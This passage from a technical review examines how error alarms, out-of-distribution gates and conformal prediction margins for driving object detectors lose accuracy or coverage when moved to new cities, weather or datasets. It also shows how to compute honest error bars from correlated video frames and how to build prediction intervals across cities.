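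That is about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones. Only 18% of the flagged frames would contain an error, compared with 15% of all frames, so an alarm would give the vehicle almost no information. At a threshold that catches half of the errors, the false alarm rate is 24% and about 27% of alarms are correct. For this reason, the researchers recommend TRIM as one signal among several. They tested it only on nuScenes and with one detector, so its accuracy in a new place is unknown.

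The same experiment also tested an alarm that went off when the detector's highest confidence score in a frame was low. Its AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance (0.5), probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and the most visible of them gets a high score.

If one missed object makes a whole frame count as an error, crowded frames are more likely to be errors. A detector that finds each person with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, misses someone in 5% of frames with one person and in 40% of frames with ten. An alarm can therefore get a good AUROC partly by responding to how busy the street is. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work that used the vehicle's state and the number of detected objects to predict disengagements of a driving system, without access to the system's internals. In a city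 where every street is busy, the number of objects would be less useful for telling frames with missed objects from frames without them.

### Unfamiliar images and missed objects

A check for unfamiliar input can raise false alarms and also overlook missed objects. Suppose a detector trained in Germany finds every car on a street in Hyderabad. The check would still flag the street, because the shopfronts, dust and road surface look nothing like the training images. It would pass an ordinary German street even if the detector missed a child behind a parked car there.

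*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether the system is inside its operating domain, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model is likely to get this input wrong. It calls unfamiliarity "at best, a rough proxy" for error. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a model usually gets even some of its training images wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge checks by how many wrong predictions they catch, because an excellent score at spotting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety.

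*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three methods for spotting unfamiliar input could predict when a detector had missed a person. On ordinary COCO photographs, their AUROC was between 0.525 and 0.543, barely above chance. On six sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches and photographs of bad weather, the best of the three averaged 0.689. Unfamiliarity predicted misses better there because many of the images were strange enough to cause them.

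A new city probably falls somewhere between those cases. If nearly every street looks unfamiliar, the check flags nearly every frame, so its flags don't identify the frames that contain a missed pedestrian. Such an alarm could be a reasonable basis for keeping a vehicle out of the city, but it couldn't help the vehicle drive there.

### When the detector and the check both get worse

The unflagged miss rate combines the two components:

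unflagged miss rate = miss rate × (1 − share of misses that the check flags)

Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in the source city and the check flags 80% of those misses. In the target city the detector misses 10% and the check flags 50%.

| Per 1,000 pedestrians | Source city | Target city |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the detector | 50 | 100 |
| Missed and flagged | 40 | 50 |
| Missed and not flagged | 10 | 50 |
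| Unflagged miss rate | 1% | 5% |

Misses double, and the share of them that the check fails to flag grows by a factor of 2.5, from 20% to 50%, so unflagged misses rise fivefold. An engineer who measured only the detector in the target city, and assumed the check worked as well as it did at home, would expect an unflagged miss rate of 2%.

The check raises 40 correct alarms in the home city and 50 in the target city, because the detector misses more objects there. A log of correct alarms could therefore look better while the vehicle becomes more dangerous.

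Published missed alarm rates can't go straight into the formula, because they are calculated per frame and the formula uses a rate per object. If one frame has nine missed pedestrians and another has one, a check that flags only the first frame has a missed alarm rate of 50% but flags 90% of the missed pedestrians. A check that flags only the second frame has the same missed alarm rate but flags just 10% of them.

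A check can also achieve a low unflagged miss rate by flagging everything, so that rate means little without the false alarm rate. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that cover both. Residual hazard is the danger that remains with the check in place, compared with a perfect model. Safety gain is the danger that the check removes, and availability cost is the useful driving lost to its alarms. If every unflagged miss counts as one unit of danger and nothing else counts, the residual hazard per object equals the unflagged miss rate. An evaluator can also give a pedestrian in the lane more weight than one on the pavement. All three measures are specific to one model in one operating domain, and according to the paper, the same check may perform differently with another model or in another setting.

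The table above counts a missed object as safe if an alarm flagged it, which assumes that the vehicle reacts in time. Even an alarm half a second before a collision would count as a success.

### Alarms tested at home and away

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents one of the strongest recent miss predictors. Earlier versions used only the last layer of the detector's image network, while LFA uses all four main stages and learns how much weight to give each. The researchers merged the labels into two classes, vehicles and people, and counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any labelled object. LFA had the highest AUROC in every comparison. On KITTI it reached 0.912 with the DETR detector and 0.842 with Faster R-CNN. On BDD100K it reached 0.805 with DETR and 0.716 with Faster R-CNN.

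Keser and Knoll trained and tested LFA within KITTI, then trained a new version and tested it within BDD100K, so these results don't measure whether a trained version transfers from one dataset to the other. They write that the method "generalizes beyond KITTI", meaning that the design works again after retraining on local labels, which are missing in a new city.

LFA's weights give some reason to expect alarms to work less well in new places. With Faster R-CNN, LFA gave half of its weight to the second stage on KITTI and two-thirds to the third stage on BDD100K. An alarm trained on KITTI's Karlsruhe footage might therefore rely on the wrong part of the detector in New York.

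The missed alarm rates need care too. With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA missed only 3% of error frames, but an AUROC of 0.716 limits how good that can be. If the curve behind the AUROC has the usual bowed shape, an alarm that catches 97% of errors must also flag at least 54% of the good frames. (On KITTI, Keser and Knoll trace some false alarms to objects that annotators had left unlabelled.)

In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) did move alarms between the two datasets. They used the same two merged classes and counted a frame as an error if the detector's mAP on it fell below 0.5. The table gives AUROC for two of their alarms, one that uses the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the activations and one that uses only the strongest activations.

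| Detector | Alarm reads | On KITTI, trained there | On KITTI, trained on BDD100K | On BDD100K, trained there | On BDD100K, trained on KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | summary statistics | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| FCOS | strongest activations | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Faster R-CNN | summary statistics | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Faster R-CNN | strongest activations | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
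| YOLOv8 | summary statistics | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| YOLOv8 | strongest activations | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Every alarm lost most of its ability to tell good frames from bad ones when tested on a dataset it was not trained on. The best alarm trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of 0.92 on KITTI, but the same kind of alarm trained on BDD100K reached only 0.54 on KITTI. BDD100K is larger and far more varied than KITTI, so variety in the training images did not prevent the drop.

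The alarm thresholds also failed. The 22 transfer tests included two further kinds of alarm. In ten tests, the alarm missed about 2% of the error frames or fewer, but AUROC was only 0.38 to 0.64, so these alarms were catching errors by flagging nearly every frame. In six others, the alarm missed more than 85% of the error frames. An engineer who had set the threshold on data from the original setting could not have known in advance which would happen.

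An earlier study, *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2021), found much better transfer in one direction. It also used summary statistics and Faster R-CNN, with two sizes of image network. Alarms trained on KITTI reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.83 on BDD100K, slightly above the 0.82 and 0.80 of alarms trained on BDD100K itself. Alarms trained on BDD100K did poorly on KITTI, reaching 0.70 and 0.59, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for alarms trained on KITTI.

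The result may have been good because the detector's errors were easy to predict. The detector was also trained on KITTI, which has only clear daytime images, and its mAP on BDD100K was far below that of a detector trained on that dataset. If most of its failures happened at night, an alarm only needed to detect darkness. Another test in the study partly supports this explanation. An alarm that used features from a network trained to recognise types of places, and nothing from the detector, reached 0.84 for the smaller detector but only 0.64 for the larger one, so the explanation is incomplete at best. The local alarms also monitored a different, better detector, whose remaining errors may have been harder to predict.

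With the larger network, the alarm trained on BDD100K caught 81% of the poor frames on KITTI, compared with 52% on BDD100K. Rahman and colleagues conclude that alarms become more useful in new places, but this alarm probably caught more errors mainly because it went off more often. Its AUROC on KITTI was only 0.59. By the same reasoning as for LFA, catching 81% of the poor frames with an AUROC that low means also flagging roughly two-thirds of the good ones.

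An easier test set can also make an alarm seem to transfer. *Failing to Learn* trained its alarm on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, and the alarm performed better on KITTI than on the game images. The paper attributes this to KITTI's scoring rules, which leave out many of the small and largely hidden objects that the game images include.

Changing datasets changes the camera and the labelling rules as well as the streets, so these tests can't isolate how much of an alarm's drop in performance is due to the new place. They do show that a good score on one driving dataset is poor evidence of a good score on another.

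### Refusing images that look unsafe

Some checks act as gates, so the system uses the detector's output only on the images they accept and falls back on something else for the rest. The usual score for a gate is the detector's recall on the accepted images, which can be misleading in a way that AUROC is not.

Zimmermann and colleagues built a gate called KGFP for a person detector. It compares two descriptions of each image, one from the detector's activations and the other from DINO, an earlier version of the DINOv2 image network. KGFP converts each description into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. Training makes the angle small when the detector has found everyone in the image and large when it has missed someone.

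The researchers set the threshold on COCO so that the gate rejected 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. They kept that threshold for six other sets: bad weather, cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects and tattoos. None of these is driving video, and only the weather set resembles what a vehicle's camera would record.

| Test images | Recall on all images | Recall on accepted images | Reduction in miss rate |
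|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% | 57% |
| Weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 16% |
| Average of the six sets | 29.1% | 34.2% | 7% |

The weather result is the most informative for driving. The detector worked about as well in bad weather as on COCO, and slightly better by this measure. But the gate added only 5 points of recall, compared with 20 on COCO. A test of the detector alone would have shown no problem, even though the protection from the gate had mostly gone. (The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both COCO and the new sets, which its own results contradict.)

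The fixed threshold may explain part of the weakness. KGFP still ranked images fairly well on the six sets, though its AUROC fell from 0.929 on COCO to an average of 0.803. A different threshold might have worked better, but choosing it would require labelled images from the new setting. Even conformal prediction, which sets thresholds with a statistical guarantee, relies on representative labelled examples.

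Recall on accepted images can rise without the detector finding more people. Suppose the detector finds 76 of 80 people on open streets and 10 of 20 in dense crowds, for a recall of 86%. If the gate rejects every image of a crowd, all 20 people in crowds are left out of the count, including the 10 the detector found, and recall on accepted images is 76 out of 80, or 95%.

The gate is still useful in this example. Four people in 100 are now missed without a warning, down from 14, provided that the vehicle can cope with the crowds some other way. But a much more cautious gate could have the same 95%. If it accepted images with only 20 of the 100 people and the detector found 19 of them, the unflagged miss rate would be 1%, and the vehicle would have to manage without its detector for the other 80 people. The missing quantity is the share of people who appear in accepted images:

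unflagged miss rate = share of people in accepted images × (1 − recall on accepted images)

Zimmermann and colleagues don't report the unflagged miss rate, which is the share of all people that the detector missed in images the gate accepted, but their figures set an upper limit on it. The detector found 64.3% of all the people in COCO, so the people it found in accepted images can't exceed that share. Because it found 84.5% of the people in accepted images, those images can contain at most 76% of all the people (0.643 ÷ 0.845). It missed the other 15.5% of the people in those images, so the unflagged miss rate on COCO was at most 12%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 26% for the weather set. The true rates could be much lower if the gate refused many more images, but the car would then drive without the detector more often.

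Refusing images at random would leave recall unchanged on average, so the rise in recall shows that KGFP tends to refuse harder images. But the rise doesn't measure how many people the vehicle would have to protect by other means.

### How much a German model can label elsewhere

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, report both the share that a gate accepts and the error that remains. They tested three models trained on Cityscapes that assign a class to every pixel. Their gate also works on pixels, so it can reject one part of an image and accept the rest.

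The check measures how unusual the model's output is for the class it has chosen. For each class, the researchers collected the outputs for training pixels that the model had classified correctly, then calculated their mean μ and covariance S, which describes how the outputs vary together. For a new output o, the check calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

This distance measures how far the output is from the mean, relative to how much correct outputs vary in that direction. If correct outputs vary widely in some direction, a large deviation there adds little to the distance. The check rejects pixels whose distance exceeds a threshold.

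The researchers defined error as 1 minus the IoU between the predicted and labelled areas. Their example requirements were at most 15% error, with at least half of the pixels accepted. They tested the models on new Cityscapes images and on three other datasets. KITTI-360 is a later collection from Karlsruhe, labelled in the Cityscapes style, and A2D2 is Audi's collection from south-eastern Germany. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

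| Test images | IoU on all pixels | AUROC of the check | Pixels accepted at 15% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | 0.06–0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | 0.01–0.2% |

On Cityscapes, error was already between 18% and 20% without the check, and rejecting only 1% to 2% of pixels lowered it to 15%. On the American images, reaching 15% meant rejecting more than 99% of pixels. The paper's abstract correctly says that the check can drastically reduce error even on unseen datasets, but on the American images it leaves too few pixels for a vehicle to drive by.

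Worse predictions explain only part of that collapse. As in the arithmetic for pedestrians, the check got worse too. With an IoU of around 50%, the models still labelled many pixels in the American images correctly, and an ideal check would have accepted all of those. The drop in AUROC shows that the distance had become much less reliable for separating correct pixels from incorrect ones.

Distance from the training cities doesn't explain the pattern well. A2D2 is German, but two of the three models could keep less than 1% of its pixels. Henriksson and colleagues point to A2D2's finer class definitions and to some BDD100K images in which the camera doesn't face straight ahead. The choice of model also mattered. The model with the highest IoU on Cityscapes kept 0.3% of the A2D2 pixels, while another, whose Cityscapes IoU was less than two points lower, kept 43%.

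These shares are also a best case, because the researchers varied the threshold separately for each image, between the smallest and largest distances in it. They say this would be infeasible on the road. A vehicle would need one threshold chosen in advance.

Tightening the threshold does not reliably make up for a weaker check. In several of the tests on new datasets, it made the accepted pixels less accurate. One model's error rose because the check discarded a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones.

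## Statistical guarantees for boxes and the conditions they need

Unlike an alarm trained on a detector's past mistakes, conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds a margin to a model's output, chosen so that the result contains the true answer with a set probability, such as 90%. For a detector, that usually means enlarging each predicted box until it probably contains the whole object. The guarantee holds for any detector, even a bad one, but it requires labelled objects that are representative of the ones the vehicle will encounter, and objects labelled in another city may not be.

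### Calculating the margin

The calculation starts from a calibration set, which consists of labelled objects that the detector did not train on. For each object, software measures how far the true box sticks out beyond the predicted one on the worst of its four sides. If the true box extends 3 pixels past the left edge and 8 pixels past the bottom edge, the error is 8 pixels. The software sorts the n errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position

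k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where a is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. That error becomes the margin. With 99 calibration objects and a = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 14 pixels, every side of every new box moves outwards by 14 pixels.

This works because, if the new object is just like the 99 calibration objects, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It fits within the margin if it takes one of the first 90, which has a probability of 90%. With only eight calibration objects, k would be 9, and since there is no ninth error, the method can't give a finite margin.

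This argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Errors on independent random draws from one city's traffic meet this condition, but errors on calibration objects from Boston and a new object from Singapore generally don't. Neighbouring frames of one video may also violate it, because they show the same objects.

If the calibration objects and the new object are exchangeable, the enlarged box contains the true one with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over new objects and possible calibration sets. For a single calibration set, coverage (the share of new objects whose true boxes fall within the margins) can be lower. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) give the expected spread in coverage in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*. With 1,000 calibration objects, coverage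 should be between about 88% and 92%. With 99 objects, the same formula gives a range of roughly 84% to 96%.

The detector's training data doesn't have to resemble the new objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the calibration and test data need to come from the same distribution. A detector trained in Germany can therefore have valid margins in Hyderabad if engineers calibrate them on labelled objects from Hyderabad. If the detector draws poor boxes there, the margins will be wider but still valid.

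### Pedestrians without a box

Enlarging boxes by a margin does not protect a pedestrian the detector has missed, because there is no box to enlarge. Timans and colleagues calibrated on objects that the detector had matched with an IoU of at least 0.5, and they state that their guarantee does not cover undetected objects. If a detector finds 70 of 100 pedestrians and the enlarged boxes contain 90% of those 70, coverage is 90% among detected pedestrians but only 63% among all pedestrians.

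Andéol and colleagues bring missed objects into the guarantee by calibrating the confidence threshold as well as the margins. They use conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of a failure rate. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, apply this step with the share of objects missed in each image as the loss. They choose the highest confidence threshold for which

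(n × average miss share + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a

The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the new image. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 20%, the average share missed on those images can be at most 19.2%.

Like a missed alarm rate, this guarantee averages over images rather than people, so it can hold even if the detector misses most of the people in a few crowded images. Some limits are also impossible to meet. Taylor and colleagues found that their detector missed 11% to 18% of objects even at a confidence threshold of 0.001, so no threshold could bring that share down to 10%.

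### Coverage by class, size and city

Suppose 90% of the calibration and test objects come from city A and 10% from city B. If the margins cover 95% of the objects in A and 45% of those in B, overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The guarantee holds as stated, but the margins fail for more than half of the objects in B. The same can happen with a rare class.

Timans and colleagues address the problem for classes by calculating a separate margin for each class. But a detector that mistakes a bus for a car would then apply the car margin to the bus. Their method therefore first produces a set of possible classes, calibrated to include the true class 99% of the time, and then applies the widest margin of any class in the set. If the set is "car or bus" and the margins are 12 and 30 pixels, the box gets the 30-pixel margin.

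They tested the method on COCO, Cityscapes and BDD100K with detectors trained only on COCO. On all three datasets it reached its target of about 90% coverage for boxes, averaged over six classes: people, bicycles, motorcycles, cars, buses and trucks. On BDD100K, the box step alone met the target for each class. Using only the detector's top class instead of a set of classes tended to give too little coverage. The success on driving images supports the point that the calibration data matters more than the training data. It isn't evidence of transfer to a new city, because the researchers split each dataset at random and the calibration and test images therefore came from the same places.

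Coverage was much less even across object sizes. The table gives results for the box step, which puts a range around each edge of the box. The fixed ranges have the same width for every object in a class, while the adaptive ranges widen when five detectors predict different positions for the edge.

| Dataset | Range | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | fixed | 94.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 86.0% |
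| COCO | adaptive | 93.6% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Cityscapes | fixed | 92.8% | too few | 97.8% | 87.9% |
| Cityscapes | adaptive | 92.3% | too few | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| BDD100K | fixed | 91.3% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 76.6% |
| BDD100K | adaptive | 90.8% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% |

On BDD100K, the fixed ranges covered almost every small object but only 77% of large ones. Large objects in a dashcam image are often the closest, so the shortfall was probably where errors are most dangerous. The adaptive ranges mostly fixed this, but they needed five detectors and were wider, averaging 64 pixels instead of 51. Even the 51-pixel range allows an error of about 26 pixels either way. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, taken with a 65-degree lens, that is about half a metre at 20 metres and 1.5 metres at 60 metres. Margins that wide could make a clear gap between two parked cars look blocked.

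Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, derived adaptive margins from a single detector's own uncertainty estimates for each box edge. On KITTI, this raised the average IoU between the enlarged and true boxes from 75% to 80%, but coverage fell from 75% to 72%.

Ries and colleagues apply a = 0.1 to each edge separately, so those coverage figures should not be judged against a 90% guarantee for whole boxes. Each of the four edges can fail 10% of the time, which leaves a guarantee of only 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60% for the box. A 90% guarantee for the box would need a = 0.025 per edge. Comparing two conformal detectors therefore requires knowing whether each stated percentage applies to an edge, a box or an image.

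### Guarantees that failed at night and in fog

Taylor and colleagues tested whether a detection guarantee holds when conditions change. They used YOLOv8x, a detector trained on COCO, and set its confidence threshold on clear daytime images from BDD100K so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. On night images from the same dataset, with the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36%, which is 1.4 to 1.8 times the limit.

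They also tested the detector on DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real images of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand. With one threshold calibrated on all four conditions together, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog and exceeded the 20% limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. As with city B, better results in the other conditions hid the failures in fog.

These tests concern missed objects, and none of the detection studies tested box margins from one city in another. Image classification studies have tested more broadly how easily coverage fails, although their methods output a set of possible labels instead of a box. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated several networks to 90% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Coverage usually fell below 90%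 even on a new test set that other researchers had built by copying ImageNet's collection process. With artificial motion blur, the most accurate network's coverage fell to 85% at the mildest level and 54% at the strongest. Coverage still fell to 68% with a method that produced larger label sets.

Calibrating on simulated images carries a similar risk. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) reports a test of a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation. With simulated calibration images and a 90% target, coverage was 80% on one set of real images and 66% on another. With an 80% target, coverage was only 31% and 11%.

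A shift can also make margins wider than necessary. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, Zhang and Alanwar (2026) predicted the paths of vehicles in nuScenes with a 90% coverage target. Coverage rose to 99.8% when the test vehicles' speeds differed from those in the calibration data. Without labelled objects from a new city, an engineer can't tell whether coverage there will fall below the target or exceed it.

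### What it costs to restore a guarantee

The most direct fix is to calibrate each group separately. In the example of cities A and B, separate margins would give at least 90% coverage in both. Taylor and colleagues did this for weather conditions. On DAWN, separate thresholds kept the miss share between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. On BDD100K at night, separate thresholds brought the miss share back within the 20% limit only by allowing 43 to 117 false boxes per image, so many that a vehicle braking for all of them would hardly move.

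A vehicle also needs a way to select the right threshold. Taylor and colleagues couldn't reliably identify fog from the camera image alone. Cities should be easier to identify, since a vehicle can look up its location.

For rare classes, the main burden is labelling. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration objects per class, but some of their own classes had fewer. In the BDD100K data that Timans and colleagues used, 70,000 images contain 701,507 cars but only 3,023 motorcycles. At those rates, 1,000 cars would take about 100 images, while 1,000 motorcycles would take about 23,000, or more if the detector missed some.

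Calibrating with too few examples leaves many classes below the target coverage and makes the output less useful. Kasa and Taylor tested this on photographs of more than 1,000 plant species, many of them rare. With a single threshold for all species, one network reached 90% coverage overall but fell short for 72% of species. Using a separate threshold for each species reduced that share to 43%, but the average label set grew from 1.5 species to 12.7.

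If engineers don't know which mix of places a vehicle will visit, they can use the widest margin needed in any place they have calibrated. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested a version of this for image classification across 26 domains. The method reached the target coverage in every test mix, while ordinary conformal prediction missed it in some. However, its coverage was far above the target, so its label sets were larger than necessary. The widest known margin would also be too narrow for a city that needs a wider one than any calibrated place.

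Weighting can adapt old calibration data to a new city without new labels. The weight of each calibration object is a likelihood ratio, which is how common such images are in the target city divided by how common they are in the source city. The margin is then the smallest one for which

(total weight of calibration objects within the margin) / (total weight of all calibration objects + weight of the new object) ≥ 1 − a

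Suppose a margin covers 95% of objects by day and 70% at night. If 20% of the source city's objects appear at night, the margin covers 90% of that city's objects overall. In a target city where half appear at night, the same margin covers 82.5%. Weighting counts each night-time calibration object 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times and each daytime one 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times, which widens the margin until it covers 90% of objects in the target city.

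Weighting the calibration data works only for covariate shift, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) adds that the shift must be known. The shares of day and night images are easy to count, but the likelihood ratio for whole street images is unknown and must be estimated. *KMM-CP* (2026) compares such estimates on molecular data and finds that common methods only partly restored coverage, though its own method came closer to the target. Weighting also cannot help with auto-rickshaws if the calibration set contains nothing like them.

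Recalibrating on labelled objects from the target city avoids estimating weights. In a test on medical images, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage failed in a new domain and recovered after recalibration on 1,000 images from it. The sample must also have the right mix of classes, because coverage can differ between classes. A calibration set of mostly cars might give poor coverage in a district full of motorcycles, even within the same city.

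Ries and colleagues took a detector trained on BDD100K, calibrated its margins on 80% of their CODA objects and tested them on the rest. Coverage was 72%, compared with 74% on BDD100K and a guaranteed minimum of 60%. They describe this as a test under distribution shift, but only the detector faced a shift, since the margins were both calibrated and tested on CODA objects. The result shows that labels from the new dataset can restore a guarantee for a detector used outside its training data, but only for the objects it finds and the eight classes that the two datasets share.

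## How much independent evidence a set of driving videos holds

Engineers who need 1,000 labelled motorcycles to calibrate a margin could film 40 parked ones and label each in 25 consecutive frames, but those labels would provide evidence about only 40 motorcycles. The same problem affects every score calculated from video, because neighbouring frames show the same objects, drives in one city share its streets and traffic, and a test drive may pass buildings that also appear in the training images.

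### Frames from the same clip

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. Survey statisticians calculate it by dividing the number of observations by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of frames per clip, and r is the correlation between the results in two frames of the same clip. Each frame counts as a separate observation if r is 0, but the whole clip counts as only one if r is 1, because all its frames then give the same result.

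The formula follows from the variance of an average. The average of m independent results, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/m. If any two results have correlation r, each result also has a covariance of rσ² with each of the other m − 1, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r.

A set of driving videos might have 200 clips of 50 frames each, with one pedestrian in each frame. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 10,000 frames give about as much information as 637 independent ones. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames, the 95% margin of error is ±2.3 percentage points. Treating all 10,000 frames as independent would give a margin of ±0.6 points.

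The table shows the effective sample size for other ways of choosing the frames.

| Clips × frames per clip | Frames to label | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 50 | 10,000 | 1,695 | 637 | 329 |
| 200 × 100 | 20,000 | 1,835 | 651 | 331 |
| 400 × 50 | 20,000 | 3,390 | 1,274 | 658 |
| 2,000 × 5 | 10,000 | 7,143 | 4,545 | 2,941 |

When r is 0.3, labelling twice as many frames from the same 200 clips adds the equivalent of only 14 independent frames. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 2,000 clips instead multiplies the equivalent number of independent frames by seven. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* applies the same formula to people and concludes that adding places to a survey is more efficient than examining more people in each place.

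BDD100K's detection labels follow this principle and cover one frame per video, although several videos may come from the same driver's trip. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames from 150 drives, equivalent to about 470 independent frames if the correlation r is 0.3. At the same correlation, the 1,844 frames from Almaty, which come from five video sequences, would be equivalent to about 17 independent frames.

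The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and the true correlation depends on the detector, the frame rate and the kind of error. An evaluator can measure the design effect from the test results. If frames were independent, the miss rates of 50-frame clips would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points for a detector with a 10% miss rate. If the actual standard deviation is 17 points, the design effect is about (17 / 4.2)² = 16.

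Measured design effects vary widely. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) tested models that predict what happens next in a video, using 27,000 trials from 704 videos. Accounting for trials that shared a video widened the error bars by a factor of up to 2.12, which corresponds to a design effect of 4.5 and an r of about 0.09. For language tests with related questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found factors from 1.10 to 3.05, which correspond to design effects from 1.2 to 9.3.

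The formula assumes that all clips have the same number of frames. If they don't, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the average size when sizes vary little, or the largest size as a cautious choice.

### Error bars for average precision

The design effect works for recall at a fixed threshold, which is a simple average. Because AP is not a simple average, researchers usually use the bootstrap instead, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing one to estimate how much a score would vary between samples.

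For a test set of 200 drives, the procedure is:

1. Draw 200 drives at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some drives will appear several times and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Pool all the boxes and labels from the chosen drives, counting a drive twice if it came up twice, and calculate AP.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

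Error bars for driving video have to be calculated by resampling whole drives. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) calculated error bars for detection AP by resampling single images, which suits a collection of unrelated photographs. On video, this method would count 50 views of one parked van as 50 separate pieces of evidence, making the interval far too narrow.

Clips from the same drive share the weather, the camera and often the traffic, so a clip may also be too small a unit. The evaluator can try larger units until the interval stops widening. *Prediction or Persistence?* compared single trials, groups of trials and whole videos in this way, and reported the intervals for whole videos.

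To compare two detectors, an evaluator should use the same resampled drives for both, because a drive that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If two detectors' scores each have a standard error of 2 points and a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.3 points. It would be 2.8 points if the scores were uncorrelated.

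Transfer loss is easier to measure than target difficulty because it compares two detectors on the same drives in the target city, so much of the random variation cancels. Target difficulty compares scores from two cities, which have no drives in common. With the standard errors above, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points for transfer loss and 5.5 points for target difficulty. A five-point drop between two cities could therefore be chance, even with thousands of frames from each.

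The bootstrap can't make up for a class that hardly appears. If only three of 200 drives contain a bus, about 5% of the resamples will have no buses, and the rest will depend on the same three drives. Bootstrap intervals also leave out the variation from retraining the detector. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) notes the same limitation in its test of software that recognises AI-generated videos.

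### From tested cities to a new one

Resampling drives from Boston shows how much a score might change with other drives in Boston. It provides no information about Singapore, however many drives are included. A claim about an untested city must be based on how much scores vary between cities, so each tested city counts as one observation.

Suppose a detector's recall is 0.92, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.82 in four cities. The mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation s is 0.043. A 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the recall in one more city, extends either side of the mean by

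t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of cities. The 1 under the root allows for the new city's own difference from the mean, and the 1/n allows for error in the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is large for small samples because a few cities give a poor estimate of s.

For four cities, t is 3.18 and the half-width is 3.18 × 0.043 × 1.118 = 0.15. The interval runs from 0.73 to 1.03, capped at 1.00 because recall can't exceed 1. In a fifth city, the detector might miss almost no objects or more than a quarter of them.

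A confidence interval for mean recall over many cities would be narrower, from 0.81 to 0.95. A company that quoted this interval as a forecast for the next city would understate the uncertainty.

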